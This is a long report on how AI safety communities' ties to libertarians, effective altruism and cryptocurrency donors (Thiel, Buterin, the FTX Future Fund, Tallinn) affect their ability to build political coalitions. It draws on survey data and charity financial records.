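# Political and ideological ties of AI safety communities and their effect on coalition-building

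## AI safety communities and what a broad coalition would require

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing catastrophes. These include existential risks, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), the field took its present form in the mid-2010s, with a focus on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The field's ideas go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a human's, could threaten humanity's survival.

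Many early members of AI safety communities came to the subject through other movements and still have links to them. Critics hold those links against the field, and opponents in the Trump administration now publicise them. It is harder to establish whether the links have lost AI safety advocates any allies than to show that they exist. The answer depends on who the advocates are, what they need allies for and which kind of link is involved.

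### The groups

Technical safety researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities, study their inner workings and devise training methods meant to keep them under control. Some work at universities or small non-profits, others at the companies that build the models. In a 2022 guide for newcomers, the AI researcher Sam Bowman described their project as ensuring that AI progress does not end civilisation. He added that its usual name, AI safety, was "extremely vague" because many projects and funders use it for other things.

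The rationalists are both a social and an intellectual community, which grew around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, and centres on Berkeley, California. They try to reason carefully about everyday life as well as large questions, using explicit probabilities and bets and guarding against cognitive bias. This has little to do with the philosophical doctrine called rationalism. The community overlaps with AI safety largely because Yudkowsky helped to start both, and Bowman recalls rationalist workshops that pushed participants hard towards work on AI risk. Some LessWrong readers also went on to build AI. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, Greg Brockman reportedly organised a LessWrong reading group at the company where he worked before co-founding OpenAI.

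Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from October 2026, traces it to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 argument that someone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save strangers abroad. The movement's early organisations dealt with poverty, and it took up AI later, partly through the rationalists. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grant-maker from the EA network, became a major funder of AI safety.

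Effective altruism and AI safety overlap only in part. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 70% of some 1,850 respondents to the 2024 EA Survey rated AI risk a top or near-top priority, and about as many gave that rating to global health and poverty. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* describes a smaller survey, in which roughly 250 effective altruists were keener on global health and animal welfare than on AI, although they had guessed that their fellow members would put AI first. The results are compatible, because AE Studio left out anyone doing technical alignment work, and the most engaged members in the larger survey rated AI higher than the less engaged did.

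In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, Mjreard describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Whether people use the EA label is therefore a poor guide to their ties. They may still be paid by an EA funder after dropping it, and some who keep it may work on malaria instead of AI safety.

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, helped draw effective altruists to AI. Justen explains that extinction would prevent all the flourishing that might otherwise follow, so avoiding it became a higher priority for them. But Bowman argues that, on the usual assumptions about the risk, AI also threatens a huge number of people alive today, which is terrible on almost any ethical view. If he is right, allies can share the concern about AI without accepting longtermism, provided they accept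 those assumptions, which many people do not.

Policy organisations try to turn concern about AI safety into law. Their staff spend their time with officials, and Bowman found them "much less culturally weird" than the other safety communities. In 2022 he reported that a popular view among them was that nobody understood the problem well enough for sweeping regulation. That caution has weakened. After the November 2026 midterm elections, *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the San Francisco non-profit Center for AI Safety, argued that preventing a catastrophe may require rules on the development process itself.

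Pause campaigners want development to stop, at least for a time. Their best-known early document is a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded, asked laboratories to halt the training of the most powerful systems for six months. The street movement is small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts attendance at a San Francisco march in March 2026 at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. The movement is also divided. PauseAI's global and American organisations split that year, acrimoniously according to *Open Thread 451*, a post on the widely read rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten.

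The marchers gathered outside the office of Anthropic, a company that seven senior OpenAI staff founded in 2021, reportedly because they doubted OpenAI's commitment to safety. Safety staff at such companies form the last and most awkward group. Justen writes that some in Yudkowsky's circle see Anthropic as a hypocrite for building what it warns about, while others, closer to Open Philanthropy, see it as the cautious developer that could set a standard for the rest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he is not part of effective altruism, though several people close to him are. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claims in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that cultural pressure, and sometimes a lack of permission, keeps current staff from discussing extinction in public.

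"The AI safety community" includes people who picket one another, but many of its members are socially connected. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found close-knit networks, a common jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. Outsiders who see one network where insiders see six quarrelling groups are therefore partly right.

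Researchers and advocates in AI ethics, a separate field from AI safety, study harms that AI systems do to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and the abuse of workers. Bowman describes the field as openly left-wing and adversarial towards big technology companies, whereas AI safety people tended to avoid contentious politics. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the labels "AI-Ethics" and "AI-Safety" only for convenience and notes that the two camps, though often opposed, share some concerns. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to the labels because longtermism is a position in ethics and biased policing software is a safety issue for anyone the police stop because of it. They trace the disagreement partly to a factual question about how likely AI agents are to escape control. *Whose Safety?* (2026) repeats the thesis of Timnit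 Gebru and Émile Torres that AI safety descends from a bundle of ideologies, abbreviated TESCREAL, with roots in eugenics. According to Bristow and colleagues, researchers on the other side reply that this thesis conflates distinct ideas.

### Four kinds of tie

A tie is a documented link between people or organisations, and it does not by itself imply that they agree. It can consist of money, people, venues or ideas.

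Financial ties are the easiest to document. Justen opens his guide by disclosing that Coefficient Giving funds his employer, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The disclosure doesn't show whether the funder influenced what he wrote, and he says he is posting in a personal capacity.

Two organizations are tied through people when the same person holds posts at both, either at the same time or one after the other. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He presumably brought his views and contacts with him, but his move does not make Open Philanthropy answerable for Anthropic's conduct.

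Shared venues are weaker evidence of ideological ties. *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, an online directory, listed an effective altruism conference in Amsterdam among its AI safety events for December 2025. Attendees could meet researchers and funders, but attendance alone doesn't show what any of them believed. Being at the same event also links two guests less closely than it links either of them to the host, who chose them both.

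Of the things that groups can share, ideas spread most widely but create the least commitment. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, both leading figures in AI ethics, worked on model cards, short documents that describe what an AI model is for and where it fails. Model cards are now widely used, but a company that publishes one is adopting its critics' idea without allying itself with them.

### What a coalition is for

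A broad coalition is an alliance of groups that share a demand but differ in party, ideology or main concern. AI safety advocates want one because they are few and ask a lot of governments. Such a coalition can supply legislative votes, public pressure or expert credibility, and a political or ideological tie that ruins one of these may not affect the others.

The standard example of an alliance based only on votes dates from July 2025, when David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and his allies tried to pass a moratorium that would have punished states for regulating AI. Steve Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed it, as did Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. The moratorium lost 99 to 1. The opponents only had to agree on this one issue and didn't have to like, fund or meet one another, but their alliance was also limited to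 that issue. In December Trump targeted state AI laws through an executive order, which the opponents could not block in the same way because it didn't require a vote in Congress.

Public pressure works more slowly, by making it politically risky to ignore an issue. Mowshowitz relays figures from the pollster David Shor in the autumn of 2026 showing that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but that AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters. With the issue ranked that low, legislators have little reason to fear losing votes over it. Team Human, a campaign that more than 60 well-known online creators launched on October 3, tries to make the issue more important to voters. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* describes the campaign's demand as an international agreement to slow AI down. People who find the campaign through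 a popular science channel may never have heard of LessWrong.

Experts' credibility depends on who they are. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) applies the concept of an epistemic community, a network of specialists with "an authoritative claim to policy-relevant knowledge", to AI researchers. Such a network persuades governments more easily when it has access to decision-makers, has respected data and helps set the initial terms of the debate. The paper judged that the AI community's credibility was unlikely to change radically, but this judgement was about AI researchers at large. It applies poorly to the smaller AI safety community, whose funders have become a political issue. That community still has some credibility. Nate Soares, who heads Yudkowsky's research institute, went to Washington in the autumn of 2026 to meet one member of Congress. He said about six came through the room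 asking what to do.

The moratorium vote shows that an alliance on a single demand requires little of its members. A lasting movement needs agreed aims, money, leaders and a way to settle disputes, and its members have to answer for one another in public. Political and ideological ties probably matter more in such a movement. A union can oppose the same bill as an EA-funded group without justifying that group to its members, but it would have to justify forming an organisation with it.

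In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 political, religious and labour figures in New Orleans, and the meeting produced the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which draws on reporting by The Verge, lists Bannon, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the signatories. Meredith Whittaker, whom Justen counts among the leading figures of AI ethics, also signed. The signatories endorsed five principles, which commits them to less than backing a bill would, and the organisers themselves called the declaration a starting point.

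Shared opponents can also make it harder to see that groups have different aims. In the November 2026 midterms, voters in many places backed limits on data centres. The Center for AI Safety welcomed the result but noted that the local campaigns had mostly concerned noise, the environment and electricity bills. Residents who have stopped a nearby data centre have no particular reason to support a law on how companies train AI models.

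### When a tie constrains a coalition

A tie can be real, embarrassing and harmless. To separate such cases from costly ones, the chapters that follow apply a test, which is this report's own and comes from no source. A tie constrains a coalition only if all of the following hold:

1. The tie exists.
2. Someone whose support matters learns of it.
3. That person withholds support because of the tie and not over a disagreement of substance.
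4. The loss changes an outcome.

Grant records and staff pages usually show whether an AI safety group has a particular tie. Surveys can show whether voters know about it. Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse*, for instance, asked roughly 5,600 American adults in early 2025 whether they had heard of effective altruism. But a national average is nearly useless for finding out what a particular senator or union president knows. It is hardest to tell whether a tie is the reason someone refuses to join a coalition, because people who dislike a group's funders often reject its claims as well. An ethics researcher who thinks runaway AI is a fantasy would presumably decline to campaign against it regardless of who funded the campaign.

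Suppose a non-profit wants a state law requiring AI developers to report serious accidents. An effective altruist foundation supplies a third of the non-profit's budget and publishes the grant, so the two have a publicly documented tie. The non-profit asks the state's teachers' union for an endorsement, and a week later the union's political director reads about the grant in an opponent's leaflet. If she had never learned of the grant, it could not have affected her decision, even if many critics were writing about it elsewhere.

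Suppose a potential coalition partner declines to endorse a bill, and her letter mentions a grant its sponsor received. The grant may be the real reason, and she may have told colleagues that she liked the bill and would have backed it from any other sponsor. Or she may have wanted a clause on teachers who lose work to software, and would have refused the same bill from a sponsor with uncontroversial funding. Because her letter could mention the grant in either case, her stated reason is weak evidence unless something else supports it, such as her endorsement of a similar bill from another sponsor.

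The bill then gets 19 votes in a senate of 40, two short of a majority. Two senators who follow the union on labour questions vote no, but would have voted yes if the union had endorsed the bill. In this case, the tie constrains the coalition enough to defeat the bill. If the bill had received only 12 votes, the endorsement would have added two and the bill would still have failed. The non-profit would have lost an ally by taking the grant, but the outcome would have been the same.

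In a variation of this case, the non-profit never approaches the union because it hires through effective altruist conferences and its staff know no one in organised labour. This case fails the test because the political director never learned of or refused anything, yet the bill may have lost the same two votes. This kind of loss comes from an organisation's own habits, and the evidence for it is whom the organisation hires and whom it thinks to contact.

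## Techno-libertarian origins and members' politics today

AI safety's oldest political tie is to techno-libertarians, who favour rapid technical progress and free markets, with little state control of either. One of the field's first organisations grew out of a techno-libertarian mailing list, and a libertarian billionaire was for some years its largest known donor. Surveys suggest that most members of AI safety communities today lean left, though the surveys have serious flaws.

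### From the Extropians to LessWrong

Justen's history of the AI tribes starts around 1995 with the Extropians, a mailing list for transhumanists, who want technology to free human beings from biological limits such as ageing. The list had a libertarian side because people on it also discussed removing political limits, and they expected great things of intelligent machines. They included Yudkowsky, then a teenager; Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind; and Nick Bostrom, who in 2023 apologised for an email about race that he had sent to the list.

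Yudkowsky's views then were close to the opposite of his present ones. In 1998 he argued that the Singularity, the point at which machines become more intelligent than people and transform the world, would solve humanity's problems. He made "reaching the Singularity as fast as possible" the provisional foundation of his ethics. In January 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he posted a plan for reaching it to the Extropians and two related lists. That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Its declared purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", but its leaders now want to stop the development of such systems.

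The institute's concern about safety grew in its first years. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky tried to work out how to design a machine that would stay benevolent while it improved itself, but according to Justen, he never found an answer he was satisfied with. The institute kept its ties to transhumanists and sponsored their TransVision conferences in 2004 and 2005. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, which brought it closer to technology investors.

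From 2006 to 2012 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it had started with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Speaking there was a weak tie to the institute. Karnofsky (2011), then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, recorded in his notes of a conversation with its staff that he told them many impressive people spoke at the Summit but few endorsed the institute's mission. Personal contacts could matter more than the talks, and through them the institute helped one of the leading AI companies get started, even though it feared unsafe AI. At a party after the 2010 Summit, Yudkowsky introduced Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis to Thiel, who within weeks gave DeepMind its first major investment.

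The blogs gave the institute a wider audience. The economist Robin Hanson launched Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote many of his essays on rationality there before he set up LessWrong in February 2009. In late 2008 the two debated publicly and at length whether a single AI system could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind, which Yudkowsky thought likely and Hanson did not. After selling the Summit in December 2012, the institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and concentrated on mathematical research.

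### Thiel's money and his later criticism

Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, is a conservative libertarian and a major donor to right-wing causes. His support for the institute began with a fundraising drive between December 2005 and February 2006, in which he matched donations up to $100,000. He joined its board of advisers before the drive ended.

*SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong post by a prospective donor who went through the institute's tax filings, puts Thiel's gift for 2007 at $125,000. Two other large donors gave $198,000 between them that year. The prospective donor had expected many small donations but found that Thiel and a few others supplied most of the revenue. In February 2011, the institute's staff told Karnofsky that they had raised $500,000 to $700,000 over the past year, including $250,000 from Thiel. By those rough figures, Thiel gave between a third and a half of the money raised.

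Thiel's share of MIRI's total donations is now much smaller. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, last updated in April 2026, lists $1,627,000 in total from the Thiel Foundation. It classes the foundation as a past contributor, meaning that it gave less than $500 in the last five years. Open Philanthropy has given $15.9 million, nearly ten times as much. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists the foundation among the dozen donors who have given at least $500,000, several of whom made their money in cryptocurrency.

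Thiel seems to have regarded the institute as part of a libertarian programme. A speaker's biography from SMU, a university in Dallas, presents his foundation as a promoter of freedom and mentions the institute's AI research along with the Seasteading Institute, which wants to found self-governing settlements at sea. This is evidence of Thiel's motives, which the institute may not have shared. In 2011, however, the institute treated its tie to him as a credential. When Karnofsky doubted that credible people endorsed its work, the staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as their two biggest supporters. Karnofsky replied that he had already known about Thiel, but that talking to Tallinn might change his mind.

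Thiel has since turned against the people he once funded. In private lectures in San Francisco in autumn 2025, recordings of which reached the press, he described a present-day Antichrist as a luddite who wants to stop all science. His examples were Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. A potential ally who dislikes Thiel may still object that his money kept the institute going in its early years, but would find it much harder to argue that AI safety advocates act on his behalf today.

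### What the origin passed on, and where it broke

The early institute saw little role for governments. When Karnofsky asked what it was doing, the staff described theoretical research, academic papers, recruiting promising people and a planned panel of experts on neglected questions, but no work on legislation. They wanted someone to build a friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one. This would have been a private, technical project, which they guessed might eventually cost several million dollars a year.

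Libertarian distrust of the state probably contributed to this strategy, but it isn't the only explanation. The institute had four full-time employees and an idea that most AI researchers ignored, so lobbying Congress in 2011 would have been close to hopeless.

Enthusiasm for prediction markets also dates from this period. People in these markets bet on whether something will happen, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Hanson was an early advocate. Libertarians like the idea because a market, unlike a committee of experts, needs nobody in charge. But a social democrat can like it too, because people lose money when they are wrong, so its popularity among rationalists is poor evidence of their politics.

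In its 2024 surveys, AE Studio found a more direct sign of libertarian influence. Alignment researchers tended to value liberty highly, while effective altruists tended not to, and both groups cared little for tradition. Yet roughly two-thirds of the same alignment researchers supported pausing or slowing AI development, so many evidently care about liberty but would still restrict this technology.

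The open break with the libertarian approach came in 2023. After the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause, Yudkowsky replied in TIME that a pause was too little and that "we need to shut it all down". He wanted an international agreement to do this and was willing to let governments enforce it with airstrikes on rogue data centres. MIRI set up an AI governance research team the following year.

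Someone can make this change without giving up libertarianism altogether. Even people who want a minimal state usually think it should stop people from killing each other. If training a sufficiently powerful AI system could kill everyone, a ban on training it resembles a law against homicide more than economic regulation. The argument depends entirely on the premise that training such a system could kill everyone, which most libertarians who oppose AI safety advocates reject.

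These critics charge that AI safety has become a cause for state control. Justen traces the recent form of this charge to effective accelerationism, a movement that emerged on Twitter in late 2022, and to venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen. The critics fear that governments would use AI rules for Orwellian ends. They also suspect established companies, Anthropic above all, of using talk of safety to obtain rules that small competitors and open-source developers could not meet. Finally, they argue that slower progress would mean fewer lives saved.

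The charge is a strong objection to a worldwide ban, but a much weaker one to a law that only makes developers report serious accidents. Whoever enforced a ban would have to know who owned the most powerful chips and what they were doing with them, and could abuse that knowledge. AI safety advocates can also answer that they fear concentrated power themselves. Justen notes that many now worry about AI companies gaining enormous power without taking responsibility for the harm they cause.

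Not all of the accusers keep to libertarian principle either. David Sacks, who had pushed for the failed moratorium, stood beside Trump in December 2025 as the president signed the order against state AI laws. A consistent opponent of central power would have disliked much of the order, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from those with "onerous" rules.

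### What members say about their politics

LessWrong's readers have surveyed themselves on and off since 2009, and the number of responses has varied widely. *2023 survey results* (2024) gives 3,083 for 2016, 61 for 2020 and 558 for 2023. The 2022 survey, described in *2022 Survey Results*, had 186. In 2023 the question on politics was "Which of these labels do you most identify with?", with choices including liberal, libertarian, social democrat, socialist and conservative.

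The EA Survey is larger. *EA Survey 2022* reports 3,567 respondents, and the 2024 round had 2,078. Its question on politics offers positions from left to right, with "libertarian" as a separate answer. AE Studio instead surveyed alignment researchers and effective altruists separately.

| Survey | Responses | Left, liberal or progressive | Libertarian | Right or conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
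| LessWrong, 2022 | 186 | 50% | 34% | 3 people |
| LessWrong, 2023 | 558 | 61% | 25% | 2% |
| *EA Survey 2022* | 3,567 | 77% | about 6% | 3% |
| EA Survey, 2024 | 2,078 | 70% | 7% | 4.5% |
| AE Studio, alignment researchers, 2024 | about 125 | about 55% | – | 4 people |
| AE Studio, effective altruists, 2024 | about 250 | about 80% | – | 2 people |

The LessWrong figures for the left combine liberals, social democrats and socialists. They could slightly overstate the left, because some respondents who chose "liberal" may have meant it in the European sense, which implies favoring free markets.

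Libertarians were the largest political group among respondents to the LessWrong survey in 2022 and the second largest, after liberals, in 2023. This is weak evidence that readers moved left, because only about 165 people answered the politics question in 2022, the 2023 sample was three times as large, and the organiser was experimenting with where to advertise the survey. In both years, libertarians were a large minority, and respondents who chose left-of-centre labels together outnumbered them.

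A quarter is a high share of libertarians by American standards. In YouGov's *Political Identity poll results* (2023), 5% of 1,000 adult citizens said the word described them well, though another 23% said it partly did. YouGov also asked about each label separately, whereas LessWrong's readers had to choose the one that fitted best. The comparison therefore supports the claim that libertarians are unusually common on LessWrong, but not any precise ratio.

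Conservatives are heavily underrepresented among effective altruists. In 2024, those on the left outnumbered those on the right by about fifteen to one. Among American adults, YouGov's *Political Viewpoint poll results* (2024) put 34% to the right of centre and 26% to the left. The American public is an imperfect benchmark because many effective altruists live outside the United States, but a ratio of fifteen to one would be unusual in most countries.

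Anyone could take these surveys, so all the percentages are uncertain. The *2023 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2023) invited readers who never post, people who preferred other rationalist blogs and fans of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. AE Studio recruited through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum and promised a $40 donation for each eligible response, which presumably appealed most to people who already liked the charities on offer. The EA Survey's analysts say nobody knows the movement's true composition, and they suspect less engaged members are less likely to answer.

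Self-selection could easily move the libertarian share by several points, but it is unlikely to explain the scarcity of conservatives. For effective altruists to be as right-leaning as American adults, those on the right would have to answer the survey at roughly a tenth of the rate of everyone else. Some may keep quiet about their views in a left-leaning movement, but a tenfold difference is hard to believe, especially since AE Studio's smaller samples show the same gap.

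The left-leaning share of EA Survey respondents fell between 2022 and 2024, and one reader suggested that leftists had quit after the movement's scandals. The survey's analysts checked this by tracking identifiable respondents across the two rounds. About 77% of those on the left in 2022 did not reappear in 2024, compared with 73% of the centre-left and 74% of the centre, so the left was only slightly more likely to drop out of the survey. Of the 228 people on the left who did reappear, 61 had moved to the centre-left and one had become a libertarian.

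"Libertarian" therefore fits some of the founders and Thiel, their most important early donor, much better than it fits the members. It describes a sizeable minority of LessWrong's readers and few effective altruists. None of the surveys sampled policy organisations' staff or pause campaigners separately, although these are the people a union official or a senator's aide is most likely to meet.

The members' present politics make it harder to build a coalition with conservatives than with progressives, though Thiel's money might suggest the reverse. A progressive group that hesitates because of the field's libertarian origins can learn that most members are closer to its own politics, while a conservative group that suspects the movement leans left will find this largely confirmed. AE Studio, which found six conservatives among some 375 respondents, warned that the imbalance could cause the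 kind of trouble that universities have had, particularly as both communities do more policy advocacy.

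## Cryptocurrency money in AI safety

Cryptocurrency was the source of probably the largest single gift to AI safety and of the field's worst financial scandal. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) tokens that it valued at $665.8 million. The next year, a fund set up by Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave AI safety projects about a twentieth as much. After FTX collapsed that November, the fund's grants led to court claims and repayments, unlike Buterin's gift.

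### Buterin's gift

Shiba Inu is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that people trade largely as a joke or a gamble. Bordelon (2024) reported in *AI apocalypse* that Buterin had apparently received his coins as a gift only days before he gave them to FLI in May 2021. That same month he sent over 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins, along with other memecoins, to a Covid relief fund in India. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) put the estimated value of that donation at $1.2 billion. The coins were a windfall, so Buterin's gift to FLI is weaker evidence of his priorities than its size suggests.

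FLI had started 2021 with about $2.4 million. It valued the gift at the market price, which large sales of a memecoin tend to push down. According to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a compilation of the charity's tax filings, FLI lost $123.6 million on sales of assets that year. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* record a further investment loss of $150.8 million for 2022. Together the losses equal about 41% of the gift's stated value, though some of the 2022 loss may have come from assets FLI bought with the proceeds.

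| FLI, in $ million | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions received | 670.5 | 0.02 | 4.9 | 21.1 |
| Spending, including grants | 16.1 | 379.0 | 16.3 | 17.4 |
| Investment gain or loss | −123.6 | −150.8 | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| Net assets at year's end | 537.1 | 11.6 | 1.2 | 5.1 |

Nearly all of the $379 million that FLI spent in 2022 was grants to other charities, so the total is not a measure of its spending on AI safety. FLI's spokesperson, Ben Cumming, told Bordelon that the "vast majority" of the money had gone to a donor-advised fund and to non-profits that mainly manage assets. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity that legally owns the money but normally follows the donor's advice on where to send it. Cumming called the arrangement routine for non-profits with large resources, but it makes the filings easy to misread. FLI's accounts for 2023, for example,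 show it with only $1.2 million.

The money from Buterin's gift comes back to the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as FLI needs it. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* show that $21.05 million of its $21.1 million in contributions for 2024 arrived as investments rather than cash. The remaining $87,000 or so is close to the $85,000 that FLI's *Finances* page for that year lists as income from individual and new donors. Buterin's gift therefore seems to pay for almost everything FLI does.

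Some of the money has gone on to other organisations. The data aggregator Intellispect lists early FLI grants of $3.25 million to the Improve the News Foundation and $120,000 to The Future Society for advocacy on the European Union's AI Act. The Future of Life Foundation, a sister charity meant to start new organisations, took in $25 million in 2022 and spent nothing that year, according to Cause IQ's *Future of Life Foundation*.

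### The FTX Future Fund

FTX held its customers' money while they traded. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of taking billions of dollars of that money to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research. He denied wrongdoing, but a jury convicted him in November 2023. His wealth had funded the FTX Foundation, whose Future Fund opened in February 2022 to support projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

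The fund gave money away quickly. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 concerned AI and were worth about $20 million. Over half the AI money passed through "regrantors", more than 100 people whom the fund gave budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. The fund kept their names private and usually reviewed their proposals within 72 hours. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025, estimates that AI safety projects had received about $32 million by August 2022. The largest grant it lists is $5 million to the non-profit Ought to build a research tool called Elicit.

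The fund also supported organizations close to its own leaders. Fortune (2022) reported $13.9 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million for Longview, a grant-maker. Longview listed two of the fund's leading figures as advisers: Nick Beckstead, the fund's chief executive, and William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded effective altruism. The overlap is a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that either man profited.

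FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund's team announced the same day that they had resigned and would probably be unable to honour many grants. Some recipients never got money they were counting on. Others tried to return their grants before a court could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report.

A recipient may have a legal reason to repay a grant it has already spent. American bankruptcy law generally lets the estate of a failed company recover gifts that the company made while insolvent in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, and state laws can cover older gifts. A recipient who acted honestly has only a limited defence, even if it spent the money on the intended charitable work, because it gave the company nothing of comparable value in return.

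The American arm of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, took the safest course and agreed to pay the FTX estate $22.5 million, all the money it had received from FTX in 2022. Oliver Habryka cited the court motion in *Habryka's quick takes* and guessed that Open Philanthropy was providing the money. Someone replied only that the funding was already secure and that no new donations would go towards it.

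The loss of reputation is harder to measure. Bankman-Fried had been effective altruism's best-known new donor and a large political donor, and his fraud hurt the reputations of people he had never funded. AI accounted for only about 15% of the fund's grants as of June 2022, but a union president deciding whom to ally with has little reason to check that figure.

### The claim against Lightcone

Habryka had a stake in the question. He runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in a former Berkeley hotel, the Rose Garden Inn. Lighthaven has drawn separate criticism over some of the speakers at events there. Lightcone's grants went through the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a rationalist non-profit that held the money on Lightcone's behalf as its fiscal sponsor.

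The FTX estate sought almost $5 million from Lightcone and CFAR, and its filings linked the money to the purchase of the hotel. The filings listed payments to CFAR on six dates between 3 March and 3 October 2022, three of them in the 90 days before the bankruptcy. The estate also alleged that both organisations had failed to respond to its repeated attempts to contact them.

Lightcone denied that FTX's money had bought the venue. It said it had received around $4 million in grants from FTX and had spent almost all of it before the collapse on the things FTX had meant to support: shared offices, LessWrong, and the AI Alignment Forum (a website for technical research). It said it had offered the estate a settlement of about $700,000 out of its roughly $900,000 in assets and reserves, and that the estate rejected this without a counter-offer and went to court.

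The two accounts of their contacts are compatible if Lightcone was slow to reply and made its offer later. The disagreement about the hotel matters more for Lightcone's reputation than for its debts. As one critic on the EA Forum observed, Lightcone had received money from FTX and not returned it, whatever it had spent the money on. Money is also fungible, so a grant that pays for an organisation's offices can free other funds for a building. Lightcone could answer that it would never have run programmes on that scale without FTX, in which case the grants did not free any other funds.

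Lightcone acknowledged that it had taken FTX's money and offered to return more than the part it had neither spent nor committed, but it did not accept that FTX had paid for Lighthaven. According to Lightcone, the estate had made no concessions by the time it filed its claim. Unless another donor stepped in, repaying the full amount, as Effective Ventures did, would have cost Lightcone more than five times what it had.

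### Jaan Tallinn's mixed fortune

Tallinn's giving is much harder to classify. Fortune (2020) describes him as a co-founder of FLI and of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, and as an early backer of OpenAI. He made money by co-founding Skype and has invested in Anthropic, DeepMind and cryptocurrency. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts his wealth at about $900 million but does not break it down by source.

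The best evidence linking Jaan Tallinn's giving to cryptocurrency is his 2020 pledge to give away, each year for five years, at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, Ethereum's currency. In 2021 the lowest price was $718.11, which committed him to $14.4 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2021 philanthropy overview* reports grants of $22 million. In 2024 the lowest price was $2,100, which committed him to $42 million. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* reports a total of $51 million.

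Over five years the formula covered the equivalent of 100,000 ether, and few people would make such a promise without owning a lot of the currency. But the formula set only the amount he had to give, so he could have paid in dollars from Skype or from selling shares in an AI company, and the totals would be the same. His giving should therefore not all be counted as cryptocurrency money, though some of it probably should be.

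### What the donors got

Buterin's donation seems to have bought him more of the work he already wanted done, rather than a say in decisions or a better reputation. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) says on its current *Finances* page that he is its largest donor by far and has no formal or informal role in its decisions. This is FLI's own account, but it is believable because he gave the money unconditionally and all at once, so he has no annual grant to withhold.

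FLI was also concerned about AI before Buterin gave it money. In 2015 it ran a grant programme for AI safety research with funds from Elon Musk. Buterin shares the concern, and wrote in late 2023 that AI could "end humanity for good". Judging by its published policies, he did not turn FLI into an advocate for cryptocurrency either. It has favoured licences for AI developers and limits on open-source models, which someone representing a decentralised, open-source industry would be unlikely to support.

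FLI's spending grew roughly a hundredfold, from under half a million dollars in 2020 to $46.2 million in 2025. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who doubts that AI threatens humanity's existence, told Bordelon she worried about how much influence such groups have on lawmakers who don't understand the technology. She added that attacks on open-source AI benefit large companies. Cumming replied that FLI was not working for those companies and that its spending was modest compared with what large technology firms spend opposing regulation. He had a point about lobbying, since FLI spent $180,000 lobbying Congress in 2023, but lobbying is a poor measure of a charity's influence when most of its budget goes to grants, research and media.

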